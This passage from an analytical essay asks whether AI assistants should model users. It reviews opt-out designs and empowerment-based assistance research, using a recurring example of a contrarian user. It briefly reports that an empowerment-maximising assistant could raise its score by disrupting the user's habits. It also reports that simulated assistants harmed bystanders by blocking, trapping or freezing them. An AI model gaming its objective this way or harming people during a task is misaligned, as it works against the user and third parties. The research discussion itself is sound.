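If the system discloses its model only on request, Vera can wait until she has finished her drink before asking. But people may not know there is anything to ask about, so mistakes can go uncorrected for years. Explaining everything without being asked is also risky. In the videos that Sankaran and colleagues showed, explaining a navigation system's suggestions lowered expected reactance by about 0.36 points on a five-point scale, while explaining a thermostat's adjustments raised it by about 0.26. Across all eight applications, explanations made no overall difference. The researchers suggest that explanations help most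 when people must act on a recommendation at once.

Letting people switch modelling off gives them the most control, but using the switch reveals something about them. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 customers strongly object to being modelled. Half of them switch modelling off, as do 45 of the other 900. A customer who used the switch then has a 53% chance of being an objector, compared with 10% for customers overall. If modelling is instead off by default, and 95 objectors and 600 others leave it off, a customer who leaves it off has only a 14% chance of being an objector.

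Regularly deleting everyone's data would also spare objectors having to identify themselves. Oberman shows that resetting an adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build up a person's reliance on it, although a reset can't restore what the person has already lost.

A system that treated "stop modelling me" as one more preference would have to weigh it against the benefits of modelling, and it would need a model of Vera to know how much she minded. A system could avoid this if it were aligned, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, with agreed standards for what a good assistant does rather than with the preferences it infers. One such standard could be that an assistant stops predicting people who ask it to stop.

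Vera would not then need to prove that her refusal was a lasting value. Whether it is lasting matters more when honouring the refusal would be burdensome, or when other people depend on the prediction. A hospital may need to forecast whether she will miss an appointment that another patient could use. It has less reason to tell her the forecast, and no reason to predict what she drinks in the waiting room.

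### Helping without inferring what a person wants

An assistant could try to increase what Vera can do without working out what she wants. Researchers measure what a person can do as *empowerment*, the most information the person's acts can carry about what happens afterwards. If the kitchen has coffee and tea, Vera's choice can carry one bit. With four drinks it can carry two bits, and if someone locks away everything except coffee, it carries none.

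Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use a version called effective empowerment. It measures how much information a person's acts carry when she behaves as she actually does, instead of as she could. In symbols, it adds up

I(act; future state | present state)

over time, giving less weight to later steps. The assistant learns to predict future states twice, once knowing the person's act and once without it. Its reward is the improvement that comes from knowing the act, so it learns to create situations in which her acts make a difference.

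They also prove that a high score guarantees the person a minimum average success across her possible goals. The guarantee holds if those goals are spread evenly over all outcomes, she can reach every outcome, her errors follow the Boltzmann model and the assistant looks far enough ahead. Because it covers only her average success, Vera may still not get the drink she wants tonight.

The tests of the method used simulated people. In one, an assistant moved blocks out of a person's way on a grid. The method did about as well as an earlier empowerment method with two blocks and much better with more. Another test used *Overcooked*, a game in which two players share a kitchen, and a program trained to imitate human players took the person's role.

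| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Earlier empowerment method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method scored highest in all three kitchens. Inferring the person's reward did no better than acting at random in one kitchen and much worse than random in another. However, the simulated players had no preference for surprising or resisting their assistant.

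Effective empowerment gives a person's choice a lower score the more settled her habit is. If Vera chooses coffee over tea on half of evenings, her choice scores 1 bit. If she chooses coffee on three quarters of evenings, it scores 0.81 bits, and if she always chooses coffee, it scores 0 bits, even with tea in the cupboard. An assistant that maximised this score would then gain nothing by keeping the tea for her, and could raise the score by disrupting her habit.

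The score also depends on whether the assistant counts its own messages. Suppose it tosses a coin to choose which card to post. If it ignores the card when it calculates the score, the determined Vera's drinks look like free variation and score a full bit. If it includes the card in the present state, her drink is certain and scores zero. A system that is trying not to steer her should include the card.

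Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a coding assistant and tested it on real people. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each stretch of a program was, then trained the assistant to complete the longest predictable stretch and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. The assistant learned from another language model's solutions to 4,138 programming problems.

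In a study of 18 programmers, 78% said they would rather use this assistant than one that simply kept its suggestions short. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and deleted less of what they had accepted. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. The difference in how relevant people found the suggestions was not statistically significant.

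This assistant predicts what the programmer will type next and shows her the prediction, but it doesn't infer what she is trying to build. A determined contrarian might find the suggestions unbearable, while someone who only wants to make her own decisions could be glad that the assistant stops when a decision comes up.

### Unwanted options and other people

More options are not always better. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which will limit their choice of holidays. A good assistant shouldn't discourage them. Vera might likewise ask someone to take the tea out of the house so that she stops defying the card, and an assistant that aimed only to maximise her options would keep bringing it back.

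Helping one person can also reduce what another can do. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander in 400 small grids. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, one that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of grids, and one that inferred the user's goal did so in 49% to 96%, depending on the assistant's abilities.

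Some assistants stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them would not have helped the user. The 96% rate came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Maximising empowerment was much less harmful in that setting, at 27%, so avoiding goal inference may protect bystanders in some settings.

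Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 grids where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, and the method doesn't settle how much weight each person should have.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a formula that gives more weight to people with less power. They first measure one person's power as

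log₂ of the sum of C²,

where C is the chance that she would attain a particular goal if she had it, reduced for delay. The sum covers every goal she might have, so the assistant does not need to know which one is hers.

Suppose Vera's goal is either coffee or tea, and her defiance is a reflex. With no card, she gets whichever drink she wants, so her power is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. With the card "coffee" on the wall, she takes tea even when she wants coffee. She can then reach only one goal, so her power falls to log₂ 1, or zero. The assistant would have a reason to take the card down even without knowing which drink she preferred.

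The assistant would still need a model of how Vera behaves under each possible goal, including whether she defies cards by reflex. Heitzig and Potham avoid estimating what a person wants, but they assume the assistant already has this model of behaviour. Someone who objects to any true model of herself would object to this one too.

Vera's objection to being modelled could be one of the goals in the sum. But Heitzig and Potham require that adding a goal with no chance of success leaves a person's power unchanged. If the assistant can't work without a model of Vera and she can't stop it, her wish not to be modelled therefore adds nothing to her measured power. An off switch that also deletes the model would make that goal achievable and so increase her power by the assistant's measure.
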